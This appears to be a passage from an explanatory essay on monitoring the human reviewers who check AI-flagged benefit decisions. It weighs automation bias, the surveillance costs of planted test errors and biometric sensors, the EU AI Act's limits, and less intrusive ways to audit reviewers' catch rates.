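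The safest policy is to use most indicators for diagnosis and keep them out of pay and rankings. This won't remove the problem, because reviewers may still worry about how managers will use the data. Offices without engagement targets have distorting incentives too. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting an AI's output. For example, the easiest way for a reviewer to clear 1,000 flags is to confirm them without reading the files.

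### The cost of watching reviewers

The combined procedure is workplace surveillance. It records what reviewers open, tests them without telling them which cases are tests, and replays their screens to other people. Eye and heart measurements could also reveal illness, medication or tiredness. Reviewers who depend on the job may not feel free to refuse.

Monitoring can also weaken the independent judgement the office needs from its reviewers, even if it leads to better-documented reviews. If Irene knows that assessors score her against a list of evidence, she may follow the list instead of investigating something odd that nobody anticipated. A reviewer who fears having a false alarm on their record may confirm a doubtful refusal.

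Defenders of monitoring can answer that claimants also have rights at stake. Someone who loses £900 because a reviewer confirmed a decision without reading the file has a strong interest in the office finding out. Employers already audit decisions in many jobs where mistakes harm other people. These considerations justify some monitoring, but only as much as the office needs to find and correct the problem.

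Body sensors fail that test on present evidence. The office found out what Irene and Samir each needed without recording their pupils or heartbeats, and the studies described here give little reason to think sensors would have helped. In the EU, the AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Mental effort is not clearly an emotion, so the ban may not cover a sensor said to measure engagement, but an employer who used one would take a legal risk for data of doubtful value.

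The office can make the remaining measures less intrusive. It could tell staff that it plants errors, agree with them on who may see the results, record only a sample of sessions, and delete the recordings after coding. It could start with pooled results and examine individuals only if the pooled catch rate is poor. However, pooled results can hide differences between staff. Together, Irene and Samir caught half of the planted back payments and a fifth of the housing errors, and a manager who saw only those figures might send both on the same course.
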